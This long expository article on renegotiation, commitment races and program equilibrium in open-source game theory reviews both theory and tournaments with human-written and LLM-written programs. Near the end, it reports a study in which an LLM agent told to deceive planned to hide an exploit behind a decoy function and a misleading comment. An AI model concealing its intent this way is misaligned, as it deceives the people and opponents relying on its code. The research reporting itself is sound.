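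Row accepts the punishment because doing so restores cooperation. Suppose the punishment lasts one round and starts again if Row defects during it. If Row accepts it, Row gets 0 now and 3 in every later round, whereas if Row defects, it gets 1 now but still has to accept the 0 later. Accepting is better if δ is at least 1/3. To deter the original defection, δ must be at least 2/3, as with tit for tat. Unlike in tit for tat, Row doesn't retaliate for the punishment, so the players avoid an endless series of reprisals. If the punishment lasts two rounds, a δ of about 0.58 is enough.

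Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only constant mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, published 1989) refuted this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) adds that such punishments can sustain mutual cooperation at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation. With the payoffs used here, δ must be at least 1/2, and the punishments have to be more elaborate near this limit.

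Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in the proof of Theorem 1. One step relies on an average payoff that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices, but the proof has them randomise independently. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, give a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. The mistake doesn't affect mutual cooperation, because players reach it by repeating a single pair of actions, so the faulty step isn't needed.

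In other games, renegotiation rules out more. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that compete on price and want to share the monopoly profit. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split that gives both a positive profit. With renegotiation, each firm must get at least about 32 per cent, because a firm with more than about 68 per cent would lose too much by punishing its rival. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test when the players are patient.

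The same condition limits the use of the destructive action H, which gives both players −10. In a repeated game with H, Column could threaten to play it unless Row always cooperated while Column defected, which would give Row 0 and Column 5. This threat fails the condition because Column would rather forgive Row than carry it out. At most, Column could punish Row by playing H with a small probability h and defecting otherwise. If Row cooperates during the punishment, Column averages 5 − 15h, and Row could get at most 1 − 11h by defecting. By Theorem 1, any efficient bargain must then give Row at least about 0.67, so H lets Column push Row below 1 but not to 0.

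### Submit, read, rewrite, run

For programs, the effect of rewriting depends on when it happens. The game now has four steps:

1. **Submit.** Each author submits a program.
2. **Read.** The authors and their programs read the code.
3. **Rewrite.** One or both authors may change their programs.
4. **Run.** The programs output their actions, which take effect.

If the programs read each other again at step 4, an author gains nothing against CliqueBot by rewriting alone. An author who replaces CliqueBot with DefectBot at step 3 gets 1, the same as if they had submitted DefectBot originally, because the other program compares its own text with the new version and defects.

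Now suppose the authors can rewrite in private, so that each program still acts on the version of the other program it read at step 2. If both authors submit CliqueBot, both programs are set to cooperate. The authors then face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both secretly switch to DefectBot and each gets 1. Rewriting removes the promise to cooperate but leaves the threat to defect in place.

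Cooperation can break down even if only one author can rewrite their program. Suppose Column's author can't, but thinks there is a probability r that Row's author can. Submitting CliqueBot earns Column 3(1 − r) on average, and submitting DefectBot earns 1, so Column's author will cooperate only if r is at most 2/3. If r is higher, Row's author also gets 1, and would gain by proving that they can't rewrite.

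### Rewriting together

Two authors might instead allow changes only when both agree, after which the new programs are final. This prevents either author from secretly cancelling cooperation, but it also weakens the threat of punishment that supports cooperation. The argument below applies Farrell and Maskin's idea to programs by direct calculation and is not a published theorem.

Suppose Row's author submits CliqueBot and Column's author submits DefectBot. If the programs run as they are, each player gets 1. Before they run, Column's author proposes the lopsided bargain in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Row would get 1.8 and Column 3.8, so both prefer it to mutual defection. But Column would have got only 3 by submitting CliqueBot. If Column's author expects Row's author to accept, Column's author does better by submitting DefectBot and then making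 the offer.

No other response to DefectBot solves this, because every response that deters Column's author is open to renegotiation. To deter Column's author, Row's program must defect against DefectBot at least half the time. Column then gets at most 3 and Row at most 1, so both would still gain by moving to 3.8 and 1.8.

Farrell and Maskin's remedy would require Column to cooperate while Row defects. In the repeated game, a deviator accepts this to regain cooperation later. Here there is no later round, and Column's action comes from its own program, DefectBot, which always defects. Column's author has no reason to replace DefectBot with a program that would earn 0 instead of 1.

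Row's author could still offer terms that are slightly better for Column than mutual defection. For example, if Column always cooperates and Row cooperates 40 per cent of the time, Column gets 1.2 and Row gets 4.2. Both gain compared with mutual defection, and Column ends up far worse off than if its author had submitted CliqueBot. The deterrent therefore depends on whose terms the authors adopt:

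| What happens after Column submits DefectBot | Row | Column | Does the deviation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programs run unchanged | 1 | 1 | No |
| The authors accept Row's terms | 4.2 | 1.2 | No |
| The authors agree to cooperate fully | 3 | 3 | It breaks even |
| The authors accept Column's terms | 1.8 | 3.8 | Yes |

The payoff from deviating depends on who gets the better side of the new bargain. If one author, chosen at random, can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that author can get almost 4.33 and leave the other with little more than 1. With equal chances of making the offer, Column's author averages about 2.67 after deviating, which is still less than 3. Deviating is worthwhile only if Column's author has more than a 60 per cent chance of making the offer. So the deterrent can survive joint rewriting, but it then depends on bargaining power, which had no role in the original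 program game.

Joint rewriting also lets authors fix honest mistakes. If two authors submit versions of CliqueBot that differ by one space, they can correct the difference and get 3 each instead of 1. An author could try to keep this advantage without rewarding deviators by refusing any change that gives the other side more than, say, 2.9. An honest author who made a mistake would then lose only 0.1, and a deliberate deviator could no longer gain. But this works only if the rule itself cannot be rewritten, because once Column has submitted DefectBot, Row's author does better by accepting 1.8 than by keeping the rule and getting 1.

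### Programs that renegotiate by themselves

DiGiovanni and colleagues put the renegotiation into the original code. An author starts with a default program, which could be anything, and adds a rule for replacing bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players. The combined program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against the opponent.
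2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both programs' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the two rules give the same new outcome, it plays its part in it.
5. If they give different outcomes, it plays the action that its default program would have played.

In the Scheduling Game, for instance, suppose the two default programs always choose different slots, so the players miss the meeting and each get 0. If both replacement rules change a missed meeting to Slot 3, the programs choose Slot 3 and each player gets 1. Nobody changes any code after submission, so no author can cancel the agreement.

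DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken an author's bargaining position, provided that opponents don't punish it. This means that when two programs don't end up renegotiating, the opponent must treat the renegotiation program just as it would treat the default program alone. Each author then does at least as well by adding renegotiation, because any new outcome the programs agree on is at least as good as the old one, and the old outcome stands if they don't agree.

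DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that an opponent would punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. But CliqueBot would do this, because it punishes any difference in text. If an author adds renegotiation to CliqueBot and the modified program meets the plain version, the author gets at most 1 instead of 3. Their assumption is more reasonable for programs that test behaviour.

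People can also have good reasons to punish offers to renegotiate. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) studies repeated games in which one player may propose a new plan at the end of a round and the other can reject it. Suppose that during a punishment, one player proposes a plan that would be better for both. The other will still refuse if the social norm rewards refusal with something even better. If the norm also makes the proposer worse off after a refusal, nobody makes the proposal. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding someone who exposes a bribe and punishing the person who offered it. Players can thus keep up a punishment that hurts both of them, which Farrell and Maskin's definition would rule out.

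### A guaranteed minimum

Renegotiation programs must also coordinate, since both replacement rules have to choose the same new outcome. One author might want a missed meeting to become Slot 1 and the other Slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't, the programs play their defaults.

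An author's set of acceptable outcomes can depend on the opponent's program. Otherwise, an author who added a modest outcome to reach agreement with a stubborn opponent might get the same outcome with a generous one. The authors also have to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to argue about which one, because an author who would do better under one rule can get the same result under another by changing the set.

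DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that authors then have reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are the two favourite slots and lotteries between them. Each player's worst efficient outcome is the other's favourite slot, which pays 1, so each player is sure of at least 1.

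If player 1's program would otherwise end up below this minimum, its author can add outcomes that raise player 1's payoff to at least the minimum while raising player 2's payoff no higher than player 2's own minimum. If player 2 was already above that minimum, player 2's payoff stays the same. Because these additions never offer player 2 a better deal at player 1's expense, player 2's author has no reason to respond by refusing outcomes that player 1 prefers. The proof assumes that authors are certain of this, and that adding outcomes better for both players never makes the selection rule choose something worse. If player 2's author makes the same kind of addition, both players get at least their minimum.

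DiGiovanni and colleagues show that renegotiation guarantees no more than this minimum, because program authors can have beliefs that leave them with exactly that much, even if their programs renegotiate several times. The guarantee doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The efficient outcomes include the one in which Row cooperates and Column defects, so Row's guaranteed minimum is 0, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection. Safronov and Strulovici find a similar minimum in repeated games, but theirs is never below the minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, so renegotiation rules out almost nothing that the folk theorem allows.

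Even in the Scheduling Game, a guaranteed minimum encourages stubbornness. Without renegotiation, player 1's author should be stubborn only if the probability b that player 2 gives way is at least 1/3. With a guarantee of 1 after a clash, being stubborn earns 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b, which exceeds the 1 from giving way whenever b is above zero. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation is safe by comparing each default program with the same default plus renegotiation, so their proof does not cover authors who respond to renegotiation by choosing more aggressive defaults.

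### Contracts that the parties can cancel

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In their version, a firm hires an agent instead of submitting a program. The agent's contract rewards it for carrying out a threat, but the firm and the agent may later agree to change the contract.

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) explains why easy renegotiation makes such a contract useless. The contract can influence an opponent only by making the agent do something that would hurt the firm if the threat failed. In the entry game, once a rival has entered, the incumbent and its agent can share a gain of 2 by cancelling the instruction to fight. The rival expects this, so it enters.

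Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, reaches the same conclusion for an incumbent firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter entry. The contract does not deter entry if the firm and its workers have the same information, but it can if one side has private information, because the two sides may then fail to agree on a change that would benefit both.

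Gerratana and Koçkesen give an example of how ignorance can protect a threat. Player 1 proposes a split of 3 units, either keeping 2 and offering player 2 the other 1, or keeping 1 and offering 2. If player 2 rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Player 2 would like to threaten to reject the smaller share, but would accept it if offered, since 1 is better than 0.

Player 2 therefore hires an agent, who collects player 2's share and must pay player 2 either 2 for accepting a proposal or 0.5 for rejecting it. If the proposal gives player 2's side only 1, the agent loses 1 by accepting and 0.5 by rejecting, so the agent rejects it. If the proposal gives 2, the agent breaks even by accepting, so the agent accepts it. Player 1 expects this and offers the larger share.

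After a low offer, player 2 and the agent would both gain by agreeing on a smaller payment from the agent, such as 0.75, so that the agent could accept the offer. But player 2 cannot see which offer player 1 made. If the agent asks to pay less, player 2 suspects that player 1 made the high offer and that the agent wants to keep part of it. Player 2 therefore refuses, and the threat to reject low offers remains in place.

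This does not work in every game. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example, the two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Player 2 hires an agent to insist on player 2's preferred option, and expects a payment of 2 from the agent. If player 1 chooses the other option anyway, the agent can offer player 2 a fixed payment of 2.5 to change the contract. Player 2 gains by accepting the offer regardless of what player 1 chose, so not knowing player 1's choice doesn't protect the threat.

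Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that contracts hidden from opponents do not change the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that two conditions hold. The firm must be able to write a contract that solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and the firm and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Hidden contracts can work as commitments when these conditions fail.

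*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models two firms whose agents have private information. The firms announce contracts publicly but can change them secretly. In some games, an announced contract can still influence the other side. This depends on whether one agent doing more of something gives the other a reason to do more of it too, and on whether the opponents' actions directly help or hurt the firm.

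A program is easier to cancel than a contract, because its author doesn't need an agent's consent. But authors could copy the protection in the bargaining example by giving the power to rewrite to someone who can't see the opponent's code or action, and so can't tell whether a request to remove the punishment clause is justified. As the second example shows, this doesn't help if the request can come with an offer that is attractive whatever the opponent has done.

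### Committing first and rewriting last

In the Scheduling Game, an author who commits to their favourite slot before the other has chosen can get 3 and leave the other with 1. Both authors therefore have reason to hurry and may commit before they have read anything, a situation called a commitment race.

In a simple version, each author either commits early by locking in the stubborn program or waits to read the other's program. An author who waits and finds a stubborn program gives way. If both wait, they toss a coin for the slot and each gets 2 on average.

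| | Player 2 commits early | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 commits early** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each author does best to commit early if the other waits, and otherwise to wait. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each commits early half the time. They then miss the meeting in one game out of four and average 1.5 each, compared with 2 if both waited.

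Renegotiation programs would raise each author's payoff in a clash from 0 to 1. But committing early would then never be worse than waiting, and it would be better whenever the other author waited. If both authors commit early for this reason, each gets 1, less than the 1.5 they averaged when a clash gave them 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that authors submit simultaneously and leave open what happens when one moves first. They note that the first author's decision whether to use renegotiation could then reveal private information to the second.

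An author could make early commitment less profitable by writing a program that waits, but gives way to a stubborn program only with probability z and otherwise insists on its own favourite slot. The stubborn program then earns 3z on average, so if z is below 2/3 it earns less than the 2 it would get from waiting. If z is 0.6, committing early earns 1.8. The author who resists gets 0.6 from a stubborn opponent instead of 1, a much smaller loss than from never giving way.

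Resistance of this kind is a threat that the author would want to cancel after meeting a stubborn program, so the author has to lock it in before the other author commits. Unlike two stubborn programs, two programs that resist in this way don't clash. Both wait, and each averages 2, so it doesn't matter which of their authors locks in first. However, the threat has no influence on an author who has already committed or who never reads it.

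Keeping the power to rewrite until the end helps an author only if the other side doesn't know about it. If the other side knows, it won't believe the author's threats or promises, and the author would gain by visibly giving up that power.

A shared deadline could stop all authors from changing their programs, which would then read each other's final versions before acting. Tennenholtz's shared computer could enforce the deadline if it also locked the files. CliqueBot's threat would then work as it did in the original game. But an author could still make a binding public commitment before the deadline, so the race to commit first would continue.

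## What happens when people and language models write such programs?

A few experiments have collected programs from people or language models and run them against each other. These experiments can show that an author wrote a punishment clause or that the clause ran, but they show that the threat deterred somebody only if it changed what another author submitted.

### Do authors write punishment clauses?

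In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to choose. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three of the 21 entries chose at random, without looking at the opponent's code. At least seven entries had no punishment clause, since four played at random and three always cooperated. Several others ran the opponent's program or searched its text, and defected if it failed their test.

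A second tournament in 2014 replaced raw source code with simulation. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse code had mostly failed in the first tournament, and ordinary programs that simulate each other may never finish. The organisers therefore gave the programming language a protected way to run the opponent.

The 2014 game also had 100 rounds, so programs could punish past moves as well as predicted ones. One entrant described a program that retaliates for any earlier defection and, in round 98, simulates the last two rounds. If the opponent defects in either simulated round, the program defects first, punishing the defection in advance.

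Language models write conditional programs too, though their instructions may encourage it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 played in pairs, and each agent wrote a new program for every match in a series of ten. The researchers repeated this ten times. Before each new match, the agents could read their opponent's previous program. The matches were either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

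The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponents where it helped. They also allowed the cooperative agents to defend themselves. A second model, GPT-4o, judged the programs and found that cooperative agents favoured "counter-measures", a label that covers any defence against the opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often.

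These programs relied on the opponent's code mainly in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon became simple variants of tit for tat. Most of their punishment was therefore a response to the opponent's earlier moves in the repeated game, rather than to its code.

The strategies in Glass's game are short texts in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and then either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies plays both roles against every strategy, including itself, which makes 81 decisions.

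Glass chose the nine strategies from a pool of submitted and AI-generated texts. One always shares, one always takes, and the other seven take only under certain conditions. Mirror shares only with strategies that would share with it. Cooperation coalition takes from selfish strategies and also from strategies that are generous to selfish ones. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares.

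### How often did the clauses fire, and at whom?

In the 2013 tournament, selbram's entry was meant to cooperate with programs that simulated their opponents properly, but it defected against everyone. Its author had expected more mutual cooperation and many more programs that copied a simulated opponent.

Other clauses responded to odd features of the opponent's source code. One program cooperated with selbram's because selbram's code contained the word "quine". Another program simulated its opponent and copied the resulting action. Its author found that most of its non-random mutual defections were with opponents that had unusual tests of the source code or confused tests of behaviour. One entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but still submitted it.

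One of the joint winners of the 2014 tournament defected in the last round against any opponent that didn't simulate it. Another entry simulated that last round at the start of their match and defected in response, which led to mutual defection. Another pair finished their match with 104 and 99 points, when each would have got 300 if both had always cooperated.

One experiment in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* gives some indirect evidence of how often programs retaliate, which the paper does not measure. The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents, with no coordination between the writers of the two programs in a pair. Ten pairs each played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of the 400 total moves.

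After a round of mutual cooperation, these programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. They cooperated in only 37 of the other 94 moves, which were either opening moves or came after a round with a defection. This fits retaliation, but the totals don't show who defected first. They also don't separate reactions to code from reactions to moves, and the model's instructions suggested using both.

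Glass lists every decision, so the punishments can be counted. The seven conditional strategies took the money in 17 of their 63 decisions.

| Recipient | Times a conditional strategy took the money |
|---|---|
| The strategy that always takes | 7 |
| The strategy that always shares | 3 |
| A conditional strategy that shared in return | 5 |
| A conditional strategy that took in return | 2 |

Eight of the 17 punishments therefore hit a strategy that was willing to share with the punisher. The punishers were following their own rules, which covered more than how a recipient treated them. Cooperation coalition takes from the strategy that always shares, because that strategy supports selfish players. Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition for exploiting an innocent player, and Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry. Both are conditional cooperators, but they punish each other because their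 rules differ on what counts as provocation.

Some decisions also depended on interpretation. When Glass had two other models repeat the tournament, the three models disagreed on five of the 81 cases. All five were borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy was generous to selfish players.

### Did the clauses make defection a bad choice?

The ranking in the 2013 tournament depended heavily on luck. Three entries always cooperated, but their scores differed (24, 26 and 28) because some opponents chose at random. When a reader of Mennen's post reran the tournament 100 times, the order changed.

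| Entry | What it did | Score in 2013 | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the three CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Always defected in practice | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Copied a simulated opponent, with a trick to exploit similar programs | 34 | 34.4 |
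| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal odds | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal odds | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

Mutual defection gave each program 1 point, so a program that always defected would have scored 20 if all 20 opponents had punished it. selbram's program averaged 36.2, more than any program except Quinn's. Defecting was a good choice against these opponents because too few of them punished it.

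Quinn's program took advantage of two weaknesses in other programs' tests. It cooperated with CooperateBot to get cooperation from opponents that checked how it treated CooperateBot. It also waited nine seconds, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. The wait didn't improve Quinn's own score, but it lowered a rival's. Because only the ranking mattered for the prize, the tournament rewarded this, unlike the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

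In Glass's tournament, the strategy that always takes came last. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives both players 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Over two games, with each player as dictator once, mutual sharing gives each player 6.87. The strategy that always takes gets 7.55 against the one that always shares, but only 4.11 against each conditional strategy.

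Deterrence is easier in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. Taking adds 0.68 to the taker's payoff and punishment subtracts 3.43, so a clause needs to fire only about 20 per cent of the time to make taking unprofitable, compared with half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Extra punishment didn't help Cooperation coalition, which scored 59.005, slightly less than Mirror's 59.055. It took from five more strategies than Mirror did, which raised its score by 3.38. But Chivalry alone cancelled that gain by refusing to share with it in return, which lowered its score by 3.43.

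*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies which of eight programs would spread through a population. The researchers chose the programs, copying three from the 2013 tournament. They used proved outcomes for all but two pairings, where they had to assume the answer to an open question about proof length. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores −1. Programs meet at random, and those that score above average become more common.

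Every simulated population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived (the paper's version is called DupocBot and has a limited proof search). In most, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a program that cooperates with anything that cooperates with CooperateBot. In one variant with ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

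The paper also finds that both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The payoffs explain this figure. Suppose a share c of the population is CooperateBot, a share t is TitForTatBot, and the rest is FairBot, so that everyone gets 2. A newcomer that always defects gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from the others, so it gains nothing if

3c ≤ 2.

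Another newcomer, OBot, comes from the 2013 tournament. It cooperates with CooperateBot, exploits TitForTatBot and gets 0 from FairBot. It gains nothing if

2c + 3t ≤ 2.

The smallest share of FairBot that satisfies both conditions is 1/9, with c = 2/3 and t = 2/9. Most of the population can therefore lack a reliable punishment clause, as long as enough programs have one.

Threats did better in these two studies than in 2013 largely because the tests worked. A capable model applied Glass's strategies, and the simulated population used outcomes that bugs could not affect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also measured how well models can read code, by having them predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84 per cent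 with every name in the code scrambled. These are 2025 models, and the programs' authors were not trying to fool a reader.

### Did a clause change what anyone submitted?

The best evidence of deterrence comes from entrants who explained their choices. One 2013 entrant had planned to cooperate only with programs that would defect against DefectBot, a condition that would have made the entrant's program exploit CooperateBots. The entrant removed the condition because other programs might punish this exploitation, but regretted doing so when three CooperateBots turned up. The submitted program also had a bug that made it crash against some opponents.

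Similarly, in 2014, the joint winner whose program defected in the last round against programs that didn't simulate their opponents considered making it do the same to those that did. The entrant decided against it because those programs could have predicted the defection.

Some people also announced threats before the 2013 deadline. One entrant warned that their program would defect unless the opponent's code began with a conditional statement whose first option was to cooperate, and a reader agreed to write such a statement. Another person said they would treat any attempt to redefine the language's basic commands as a defection. Nobody redefined them, but the person who made the threat never submitted a program and doesn't know whether it had any effect.

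The agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* could read their opponents' previous programs and respond to them. From the second match on, the judging model classified only 9.9 per cent of their strategic responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Opponents' code therefore seems to have influenced most submissions, but agents could respond by exploiting or imitating an opponent as well as by defending against it.

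In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noted that its opponent's program would not react to the agent's code or past moves. It concluded that the opponent was exploitable and wrote a program to predict the opponent's next move and take advantage of it. The agent also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment, but the final code contained neither. This is a single case, and the researchers did not test whether the agent would have behaved differently if the opponent could have punished it.

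In Glass's tournament and the simulated populations, nobody revised a program after reading another. Strategies that take or defect become rare because they earn less. These results show which strategies an author who knew the competing programs would have reason to avoid, but not how real authors respond to threats.

### Which claims remain untested?

The experiments support the concern that punishment clauses can fire at the wrong opponent, and that two cooperative authors can disagree about what counts as provocation. They provide less evidence about whether punishment disappears in equilibrium. The tournament entrants could not revise their programs after seeing the others, so their punishments don't contradict the claim that it does. The simulated populations are consistent with that claim, since no punishment clause fires once only mutual cooperators remain.

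None of the experiments tests CliqueBot fairly. The 2013 rules barred entrants from copying each other's code, and Glass banned secret signals between strategies. The programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote suggest that authors can often reach cooperation without agreeing on an exact text, although they had 20 rounds to do it.

The experiments also don't test threats that hurt the punisher, like the incumbent's price war, because a dictator in Glass's game gains by taking and a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains by defecting. No player could choose a more destructive action like H either, so the harm from extreme threats is still known only from calculation.

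No author could revise a program after reading the opponent's current code but before the programs ran. The language models rewrote theirs only between matches. Researchers could measure deterrence directly by showing authors the same opposing program with and without its punishment clause, letting them revise their own programs, and comparing what they submit.
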